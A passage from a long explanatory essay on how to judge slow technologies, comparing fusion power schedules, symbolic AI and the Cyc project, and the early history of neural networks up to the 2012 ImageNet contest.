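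A laser power station would also have to fire much more often. NIF fires once every few hours, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy* envisages about 600 targets a minute. An earlier article in Livermore's magazine E&TR, also titled *Inertial Fusion Energy* (1994), listed the requirements: cheap, mass-produced targets with a high gain, an efficient laser or particle beam that fires several times a second, and a chamber that lasts. At a gain of 100, a 2 MJ pulse from a laser with 10% efficiency would leave about 60 MJ (17 kilowatt-hours) of electricity to sell. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn 83 cents to pay for the target and everything else in the station.

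### Always thirty years away

Most well-known forecasts for fusion were shorter than the thirty years in the old joke, which holds that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000. A Livermore information sheet, archived in 2013, gave an estimate of 10 to 20 years for developing the remaining technology for a laser power station (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems now promises electricity in the early 2030s.

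The serious point of the joke is that the date recedes as fast as the calendar advances. ITER fits this exactly. When its partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016, ten years away. The schedule of 2024 put the start of research in 2034, again ten years away. (The newer date is for a more complete machine, so the slippage was a little less than it looks.)

But forecast dates can slip even when there is real progress. TFTR and NIF both came much closer to ignition during the years of missed forecasts. The forecasts still slipped because forecasters had underestimated the total distance. Repeated slippage is good evidence that fusion schedules are too optimistic, so it is reasonable to add years to any new one. It is weaker evidence about feasibility. As in Davidson's calculation for AGI, the delay should have troubled someone who believed Bhabha's forecast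 much more than it troubled Lawson, who noted from the start how severe the conditions were.

### Money or engineering

Fusion researchers often blame the delay on a lack of funding and cite a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration. The plan set out five levels of spending on magnetic fusion. The highest would lead to a demonstration reactor in 1990, and the next three in 1993, 1998 and 2005. The lowest might never lead to one. By the late 1980s, Congress was spending less than that lowest level, adjusted for inflation.

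The missed dates are weak evidence against fusion, because planners promised a reactor by 1990 only if they received a budget that they never got. The stall in the triple product is also consistent with a lack of funding, since the next step after TFTR and JET was a larger and more expensive machine, and no government built one in time.

The weakness of the funding explanation is that planners can budget only for obstacles they know about. A planner who relied on Nuckolls's first estimate would have budgeted for a laser 2,000 times too weak. ITER has received many billions of euros and is still about 18 years behind its original schedule. According to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, tests in late 2021 found leaks in the cooling pipes of its thermal shield. Mechanical stress and chlorine left over from silver plating had cracked the pipes. The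 project decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted an installed module out of the pit. The article puts the extra cost of the delay at about 5 billion euros.

Several harder problems have nothing to do with the triple product:

- **Tritium:** It decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly occurs in nature. A station producing 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power would burn about 60 kilograms a year, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. The station must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and yields one neutron, and some neutrons escape, which is why the surroundings also need a neutron multiplier, the job that Marathon Fusion would give to mercury. No fusion machine has yet run on tritium that it bred itself.
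- **Walls:** The fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in the metal and make it brittle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *How Inertial Fusion Energy Works* calls the survival of the innermost wall a key issue. Existing machines can't test it properly, because a 1.1-gigawatt station would release as much energy as JET's record pulse about every sixteenth of a second, for years.
- **Reliability and cost:** The neutrons make the machine radioactive, so robots have to do much of the maintenance, and every day of repairs is a day without electricity to sell.

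More money would probably have helped with these engineering problems too, since engineers could have tested walls and lithium blankets decades ago. Most likely, a lack of money explains much of the long gap between large tokamaks, and the engineering explains why a better plasma in 2000 would not have led quickly to a power station.

The 40,000-fold rise in the triple product is strong evidence that researchers can control a hot plasma, because it would have been very unlikely otherwise. But the rise would have been almost as likely if fusion electricity were always going to cost too much, so it is weak evidence that fusion will be affordable. Wurzel and Hsu warn that energy gain is only one of three equally important kinds of progress, alongside economics and public acceptance. They add that the designs with the best physics results may not be the first to reach the market.

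### Schedules in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a compact tokamak in Massachusetts. Its new type of superconducting magnet produces a stronger field, which confines the plasma better and allows a smaller machine. Wurzel and Hsu's projections imply a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, eight times TFTR's. In August 2026 the company said it was confident that SPARC would be the next machine to pass Q = 1, after NIF (Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Wurzel and Hsu had listed SPARC for 2027, later than the date in their 2021 paper. In July 2026 the chief executive described SPARC as about 80% complete and gave no new date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company has raised $4 billion.

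ITER received the last section of its vacuum vessel in October 2026. Workers had installed six of the nine modules of its core, the sixth almost half a year early, and they now expect to finish in mid-2027 instead of December 2027. 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* gives a schedule of research with hydrogen and deuterium from 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036, and deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain (Q) of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

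Brunton expects an upgrade to NIF to begin operating in 2032 and yield more than 30 MJ per shot, if it is funded. Pacific Fusion, a private company, broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). China aims to have an industrial prototype by 2035. Helion, another American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

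SPARC's planned successor is ARC, a power station in Virginia. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects ARC to turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid, and has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC's plasma. SPARC will not breed tritium or generate electricity, so ARC will have to do both for the first time, even if SPARC passes Q = 1 on schedule.

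## Symbolic AI and the charge of alchemy

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Ten years later no computer had become world chess champion. By then the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had published a report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that compared artificial intelligence with alchemy.

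Simon and his colleague Allen Newell worked on symbolic AI, whose programs apply explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later traced the approach to Newell and Simon's conclusion, by 1955, that strings of bits could represent features of the real world as well as numbers. RAND had hired Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. According to Brey (2001), the two men vigorously criticised his report, and RAND released it over their objections.

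### Early successes and missed forecasts

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found a recurrent pattern in the field: dramatic success on easy tasks, and then unexpected difficulties.

| Task | Early success or forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board | In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's program in 35 moves |
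| Theorem proving | In 1957 the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic | In 1960 a researcher forecast interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, and none came |
| Translation | In 1954 a computer used a mechanical dictionary | After ten years and $16 million, programs still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context |
| Reading print | In 1957 a researcher forecast a machine that would read a whole page within about two years | In 1963 an expert expected machines to handle only very uniform type |

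Arthur Samuel wrote the best early program, which played checkers and beat a former Connecticut champion. Theorem provers improved too. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 of the theorems in under five minutes, but without heuristics, the rules of thumb that Newell and Simon considered central to human thinking. Its success at proving theorems therefore did not obviously improve the understanding of how people think.

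Some admirers exaggerated small results. The cybernetician Ross Ashby wrote that a geometry program had discovered a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB matches AC, the angle at A matches itself, and AC matches AB, so the two triangles are identical and the angle at B equals the angle at C. Dreyfus pointed out that historians credit this proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, added that people had found the proof in 1956 by working through a set of rules by hand, before anyone had written the program.

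### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the best explanation of the pattern in a review of machine translation. He wrote that rapid progress in the first year had convinced researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy, which means treating an early success as evidence that the last step can be completed with the same methods.

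Suppose a team solves 90 of 100 known problems in its first year. People usually start with the easy problems, so the team would probably have a good first year whether or not anyone could solve the last ten. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, which makes the good year little evidence that the last ten can be solved, even though the team would finish them in less than six weeks at the same rate. An early success on a hard problem is stronger evidence, as when the Wrights learned to control a glider.

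Dreyfus restated the argument in 2012, writing that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. He saw no reason to think that AI was making progress or was even possible. The last part goes further than Bar-Hillel's argument can support, because the argument shows that early success is weak evidence for a project but provides no evidence against one.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 anthology of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. A man at the top of a 20-metre tree is closer to the moon by about one part in 19 million, but he has not reduced any of the obstacles to getting there, and he can't climb any higher.

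### Quicksilver and the alchemist's speech

Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy at the end of his report. He said alchemists had been so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they kept trying to make gold after centuries of failure. He thought the success of early programs had misled AI researchers in the same way.

In a footnote, Dreyfus parodied a claim by the researchers Feigenbaum and Feldman that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum" of intelligence. He rewrote it as the claim of a fifteenth-century alchemist, replacing intelligence with substances and human ability with the philosopher's stone. The parody works because the alchemist would have been right that nobody had such a proof, even though his furnace could not have made gold.

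However, a fifteenth-century believer in flying machines could have made the same speech. People usually have no proof that a goal is impossible, whether or not it can be reached, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way. Dreyfus said much the same, and proposed comparing the promises with the results instead. But that comparison tests the forecasters as much as the technology, as the missed dates for fusion show.

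### Four kinds of task

Dreyfus also tried to explain why the programs had stalled. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Good |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Understanding ordinary language, solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns | None |
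| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, basic logic | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Slight |

Dreyfus thought people manage the difficult areas because they can do three things that digital computers cannot: take in information at the edge of their attention, tell essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess player whose comments Simon had quoted simply noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then began to work through possible moves. A person also defines "danger" on the board only as precisely as the situation requires. He argued that a program would need either a crude definition or one that took account of everything, and that the second would trap it in a loop.

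The programs of 1965 did have these weaknesses. They worked when a programmer had already decided what was relevant, and nobody knew how to write a program that could decide this for itself in ordinary conversation. But Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near" for all digital computers, and that further significant developments would require an entirely different sort of machine, more like the brain. His evidence came from a few programs and from how thinking feels to a person, so it could not show what every possible program would be unable to do.

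### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote his reply to Dreyfus in January 1968, two months after Simon's ten years had ended. He began the technical argument with a chess game. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and the program won easily.

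Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the time and had made no prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If only a world champion would count, he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded, because they also hoped for programs with ordinary human ability.

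Papert also asked how anyone had measured the supposed stagnation. Dreyfus had not said what he was measuring or how much improvement would prove him wrong. He had taken most of his examples from the 1963 anthology, which reprinted the earliest work in the field. Someone who reads only the first papers on a subject will see early success and no later progress. By 1968 customers could buy several dozen kinds of print reader, and Papert said the remaining difficulty was making them cheaper than human typists.

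Some of Papert's objections need only arithmetic. Dreyfus had put checkers among the simple games because a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". A checkers position allows about seven moves on average, so the number of sequences is:

7²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶

A computer that examined a million of these a second would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus may have meant only rare sequences of forced moves, but those occur in chess too. Chess has more possibilities, about thirty moves per position, but this difference of degree does not put the two games in separate areas of intelligence.

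Dreyfus had also argued that a computer could not use context to understand language, because the context depends on the words and the meaning of each word depends on the context. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be found without considering the other, yet anyone who knows the method can find both (x is 100 and y is 1). The example shows that a problem can be solvable even when its parts depend on each other, though it does not show that a program could understand a sentence. Papert complained that Dreyfus repeatedly took his own inability to imagine a method as a reason to believe none existed.

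### Maturity that looks like stagnation

Papert thought AI looked stagnant to outsiders because it had matured in the same way as aviation. Early aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while later contributions came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could not have built an aeroplane. In his view, AI had similarly moved from programs that showed off a little intelligence to work on specific technical problems.

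Papert's example was a robot arm at MIT. Dreyfus had observed that the arm took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that its prospects were poor. Papert explained that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change. They knew that other equipment would reduce the time to a fraction of a second, but they wanted to learn which methods of analysing an image worked.

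This is a good answer to someone who judges a project only by its demonstrations, but it is too lenient as a test of real progress, because specialised problems also appear in hopeless projects. George Starkey's notebooks are full of technical difficulties with furnaces and reagents, and solving them would not have produced gold. The robot researchers could at least say which obstacle their work addressed, since a machine has to find objects in an image before it can handle them.

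### What faster computers could fix

Papert thought it absurd to draw conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if those machines were too small for a task, a computer with a million times the capacity might manage it, a possibility Dreyfus had not considered.

Papert was right about chess. The number of possible sequences grows so quickly that, with about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that examines them all can look only about four moves further ahead on a machine a million times faster (counting each player's turn as one move). But four extra moves make a great difference, and a program that skips unpromising moves gains more. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which depended on very fast search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, in one of the areas where Dreyfus had seen little hope.

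Chess suits a fast computer because a programmer can list the legal moves and say exactly what counts as winning. Nobody had a comparable list for a conversation or a children's story, so nobody could say what a faster computer should search.

Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to an intelligent robot. No finite machine can cross a Turing barrier. Theory barriers result from what people do not yet know. Economic barriers prevent people from trying ideas that might need a hundred person-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. People barriers result from a shortage of able researchers. He thought Dreyfus had seen a Turing barrier where none existed. Papert believed that intelligence comes from a large amount of knowledge and the operations a program performs on it, so in his view the main barriers were economic and people barriers. If so, someone could test his view by paying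 for a very large program.

### Slow or blocked

Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, described both sides of the dispute fairly in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Oettinger had produced the first mechanical dictionary and had later called the outlook for fully automatic translation grim. He wrote that progress on fundamental problems could look agonizingly slow either because researchers had reached "impenetrable barriers", as Dreyfus believed, or because very hard problems normally take a long time to solve. He thought new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology could one day settle the matter.

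Both explanations predict slow progress, so only evidence about particular obstacles could decide between them. The main obstacle, soon identified, was a lack of common sense. In the 1970s researchers failed to write programs that understood children's stories, because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky, the head of AI research at MIT, had expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest science had ever undertaken (Dreyfus, 1992, *What Computers Still Can't Do*).

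John McCarthy, another founder of the field, first set out his programme for formalising everyday reasoning in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), and always considered it hard. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), he conceded that the problem remained unsolved but pointed out that this did not prove it unsolvable. "It's just a fact that science takes a long time," he wrote.

This weak claim, that slowness does not show failure, is correct. McCarthy also had a better argument, because he could name an advance. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. A program given the facts that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and it cannot withdraw that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s, logicians began to formalise reasoning that can withdraw its conclusions. That removed part of a known obstacle, but it had taken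 about twenty years, and McCarthy did not say how many similar obstacles remained.

### Expert systems

Other researchers chose a narrower goal and built expert systems, which apply if-then rules to a single field. Programmers collected these rules from specialists. One of the first expert systems, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. Such a program could be useful without common sense because its designers had excluded every task that required it.

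Dreyfus had already argued in 1965 that programs imitating the routine work of investment bankers showed only that some human activities are stereotyped enough to write down as rules. He was right that these programs provided little evidence about general intelligence, although their buyers had not asked for generally intelligent programs.

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher in Texas, saw the same limit. He argued that designers who choose concepts to suit one task succeed in the short run but get stuck when they try to extend the program. He estimated that common sense would require a collection of knowledge 10,000 to 100,000 times the size of a typical expert system, and in 1984 he set out to build it.

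### Cyc

Lenat's project, Cyc, was to write down the common knowledge that people rarely state. The examples in Lenat (1995) include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected Cyc to learn by reading and running its own experiments once it held enough such knowledge.

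*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found knowledge to enter. They would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then looked for the most general rule that still usually held, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in a formal language. In one case, they pointed Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule about it, which saved them from entering roughly a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

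Cyc answers a question by combining such rules. Suppose a father sees his daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether he is smiling. The relevant rules are that someone who watches an event knows who is doing what, that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the father is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Unlike a neural network, it can then list every step that led to its answer.

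However, each rule is true only most of the time. If six independent rules each hold 95% of the time, all six hold at once about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. Even if each step relied on a separate rule that held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold at once only about 37% of the time.

Speed was another problem. Dreyfus objected in 1992 that a program takes longer to find a relevant fact as it acquires more facts, while people usually find one faster when they know more about the situation. Cyc's history partly confirms this. Its general reasoning method timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and around 2013 the staff quietly turned it off. Cyc then relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989, each of which handled one kind of problem quickly. One looked up chains of locations, for example, and another balanced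 chemical equations. With these, Cyc could answer some questions in seconds, so the objection was not decisive. But the engineers had to keep finding shortcuts, often by asking human experts how they did a task so quickly.

### Forty years and 2,000 person-years

Lenat planned Cyc as a ten-year project, and in the early 1990s he gave it a 60% chance of success. In March 2016, 31 years into the project, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for use. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu writes that forty years of work produced 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Lenat had intended Cyc to teach itself by reading, but it had not begun to do so.

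In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. The project ended up taking about as much effort as his higher estimate, but about sixty times as many rules. Fusion researchers can say that governments never paid for their 1976 plan, but Lenat got the effort he asked for and much more time than he had planned, so Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against his method. If an observer had accepted his 60% and thought that a sound project had an 80% chance of succeeding within the next thirty years, thirty years without success would have lowered the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, or a probability of 23%.

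Cyc also tested Papert's view that the main barriers were economic and human. The project used twenty times the hundred person-years in his example, and it ran on laptops with far more than a billion bits of memory. More people would probably not have helped, since Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total. The remaining barrier seems to have been theoretical, because nobody knew how to get from a large stock of written rules to a program that could add to them without help.

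Secrecy makes Cyc harder to judge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot tell how extensive Cyc's knowledge is, and suggests that other researchers may have ignored its approach because the system was closed. Secrecy could explain why few people used Cyc, but not why it failed to learn by reading, since its own staff had full access.

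*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) was kinder, calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic, though Wolfram had never managed to use it. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models would need something like Cyc before people could trust them, because Cyc can show where each step of an argument comes from. That would give written rules a useful supporting role, which is much less than Lenat set out to achieve.

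### From digital computers to written rules

By 1992 Dreyfus had a better argument than the one he had published in 1965. He admitted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, and called it a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Such a programme starts with impressive results in a limited area and then meets problems that resist its methods. Researchers leave once a more promising alternative appears. An observer can check each part of this description without knowing whether the programme will eventually succeed. The argument also applies to only one approach, so another could still succeed.

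The alternative he had in mind was the neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. Researchers simulated these networks on ordinary digital computers. In 1965 he had said that progress in the hardest areas would need an entirely different sort of machine, but now he accepted the same machines with a different kind of program. In effect, he attributed the limit to written rules instead of digital computers. Digital computers have since learned to translate and to recognise distorted patterns, so his 1965 claim was wrong. His later claim fits the history of Cyc much better.

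Dreyfus warned that supporters of neural networks, like the AI researchers of the 1960s, might be basing their hopes on a few successes that would not generalise.

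## Neural networks

When Dreyfus gave that warning, researchers had been working on neural networks for almost fifty years and had twice raised hopes they could not meet. Another twenty years passed before a network won a contest that most of the field took seriously. Today's language models are neural networks, and in November 2026 one of them, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis. For most of its history, an observer would have had trouble telling this successful project from a failed one.

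### Units that learn

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, described the nerve cell as a logical device. Their simplified cell adds up its input signals and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A cell with two inputs fires only when both are on if the threshold is 2, and when either is on if the threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells could carry out any operation of basic logic, but a person had to choose every connection.

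What was missing was a way to learn the connections, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt supplied one in 1957. His perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers 1 if the total reaches a threshold, or 0 if it does not. After each mistake it changes its weights:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − given answer) × input

If the perceptron outputs 0 when it should have output 1, the learning rule raises the weight of every active input, so the total will be higher the next time the same example appears. Mathematicians soon proved that if any set of weights gets all the examples right, the rule will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections.

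At a demonstration in 1958, a simulated perceptron learned within about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported afterwards that the Navy, which had paid for the work, expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The demonstration was good evidence that a machine could learn a distinction nobody had programmed, but almost no evidence about whether it would ever talk, because a machine that could never talk would have sorted the cards just as well.

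### The critique of 1969

Minsky and Papert, the two MIT researchers who had argued for symbolic AI, worked out in their book *Perceptrons* what Rosenblatt's machine could not do. The best-known example needs only two inputs. Suppose a perceptron should answer 1 when exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it has to satisfy four conditions:

0 < t (neither input is on, so the answer is 0)

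w₁ ≥ t (only the first is on, so the answer is 1)

w₂ ≥ t (only the second is on, so the answer is 1)

w₁ + w₂ < t (both are on, so the answer is 0)

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the machine trains.

Researchers knew in 1969 that a middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are on, and the output unit fires when the first does and the second does not. But Rosenblatt's rule could not train the middle units, because it compares a unit's output with the correct one, and nobody knew the correct output for a middle unit.

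Minsky and Papert wrote that extending the perceptron to more layers would probably be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgment and asked others to test it, but it was wrong. The year before, Papert had complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine a method as a sign that none existed.

Funding for all kinds of AI research became scarce in the 1970s, after official reviews in Britain and the United States were strongly negative. An observer could still have seen that neural network researchers now knew precisely what obstacle they faced, which was how to train the middle layer. Alchemists never had such a precise statement of their problem.

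### Backpropagation

Several people independently found a method for training multilayer networks. According to *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 essay from the research group MIT FutureTech, Rosenblatt had discussed deeper networks by 1962, and early versions of the method appeared repeatedly before the field took notice. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986 under the name backpropagation.

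The method replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed. The smallest possible example has one input, one middle unit and one output, and leaves out the curve:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input

Let the input be 1, w₁ be 0.5 and w₂ be 2. The output is 1, and suppose it should be 2. If the error is half the square of the difference, calculus gives its slope for each weight:

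slope for w₂ = (1 − 2) × 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

slope for w₁ = (1 − 2) × 2 × 1 = −2

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising w₁ reduces it faster. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives w₂ = 2.05 and w₁ = 0.7. The output becomes 1.435, which is closer to 2. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct value for the middle unit.

A programmer could find the same slopes by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for every example. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation as running the network forwards.

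### The view from 1995

An observer in 1995 knew that researchers had removed the obstacle of 1969 and had produced some real results. At Bell Labs in 1989, LeCun and colleagues had trained a network for three days on about 7,300 handwritten digits from envelopes. It misread 5% of digits outside its training set. At IBM, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network had played 1.5 million games against itself and then lost to one of the world's best players by one point over forty games. Mathematicians had also proved that a network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function, though they had not shown that training would find the right weights or that the network would be small enough to build.

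On the other side, Mitchell recalls that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on fairly simple examples but did not scale to complex problems. AI's reputation was so poor that Mitchell, on finishing a doctorate in 1990, was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

Deep networks were hard to train partly because the sigmoid, the activation function in common use, has a slope of at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one such slope at every layer, so after ten layers this factor alone can shrink the signal to 0.25¹⁰, about a millionth of its original size. The early layers therefore hardly learned. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, had described the problem in his 1991 thesis, which was in German and which few people had read.

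In March 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group, and Vladimir Vapnik, a theorist there who had helped to invent a rival method, made two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in quantitative terms why large networks work well on large collections of data. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks like those of 1995. Both men lost, because nobody had the theory by 2000 and banks were still reading cheques with such networks in 2005.

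The best evidence of direction was less well known. In 1993, Corinna Cortes, with Jackel, Vapnik and two others, had shown that a network's error fell along a regular curve as the number of training examples grew. They could train on a small part of the data and predict what the error would be after training on all of it. This was a measured trend, like the rise in the duty of steam engines, though only for narrow tasks such as reading digits.

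Nobody could tell how much bigger a network would have to be to do something as hard as holding a conversation. The human brain showed that some network could do it, as birds had shown that flight was possible. But the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the Bell Labs network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights.

A reasonable observer in 1995 could have concluded that neural networks would become a standard tool for recognising patterns and would improve as computers did. The lack of a thinking machine after fifty-two years was weak evidence against the technology, because nobody had yet been able to run a large network. But the observer had no good grounds for predicting that networks would produce fluent language within thirty years, or for ruling it out. Estimates of 10% and 40% would both have been defensible.

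### What today's training would have cost

Some researchers at the time suspected that slow computers were the main problem. In a 1990 review of thirty years of work, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that limited speed kept networks "relatively small". MIT FutureTech has since estimated what it would have cost to train a present-day model on the hardware of earlier periods. The group assumes that training Anthropic's language model Claude Opus took about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The last column of the table follows from the group's assumptions about speed.

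| Year | Hardware | Cost in 2026 dollars | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer | 9 billion trillion | 6 million billion years |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | 12 billion | 470 years |
| 2026 | One H100 chip from Nvidia | 105 million | 8,000 years |

(Companies use many chips at once, and 100,000 of them would finish the job in about a month.)

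The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the world's present annual output, so no amount of enthusiasm or funding would have been enough. A government or a very large company could have paid the 2012 figure. On this evidence, computing power was the limiting factor for most of the project's history, and even a researcher who had every modern idea in 1970 could not have built a modern language model.

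The group argues that hardware efficiency accounted for most of the progress before 2012 and investment for most of it since. By its dollar figures, the cost of training fell about 700 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012 and 114-fold afterwards. (The essay gives the first ratio as 719 trillion, which does not match the dollar figures.) But the first period lasted 66 years and the second 14, so the cost halved about every 1.7 years in the first and about every two years in the second. Hardware has therefore improved almost as fast since 2012 as before. Spending growth changed more, from 1.5-fold a year before 2012 to 4.3-fold a year since, by the group's estimate.

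The estimate also leaves out ideas and data. Nobody could have built Claude Opus in 2012, even with $12 billion, because the network design it uses didn't exist until 2017. MIT FutureTech replies that faster computers would have brought the ideas sooner, since impressive results attract researchers and show them which directions are promising. The internet, which supplied the training text, also depended on cheap computers. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what would have happened.

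People could defend a failing project forever by saying that the computers are too slow. Brooks, the roboticist who distinguished the four time scales, made roughly this complaint in 2019 in a passage that Mitchell quotes. He thought Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had let people believe they were making progress when perhaps they were not. Faster machines improve the results of almost any method, so judging one method requires comparing it with others that run on the same machines.

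### The contest of 2012

The annual ImageNet contest made that comparison possible. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and each program then had five guesses at the category of each new picture. The winner in 2011 was wrong 25.8% of the time. In 2012 the best entry that did not use a neural network was wrong 26.2% of the time, so the older methods had stopped improving. The network that Hinton and two of his students entered was wrong only 15.3% of the time.

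They had trained it for about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Their rivals had the same photographs and could have bought the same chips, so better hardware alone can't explain the result. It would have been very unlikely if networks had been no better than other methods at using large amounts of data and computing. Most researchers in the field changed their minds within a couple of years.

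Mitchell attributes the change to large collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. One of these methods, used in Hinton's network, replaced the smooth curve with a function whose slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so multiplying by the slope many times no longer shrinks the signal.

### Predicting the next word

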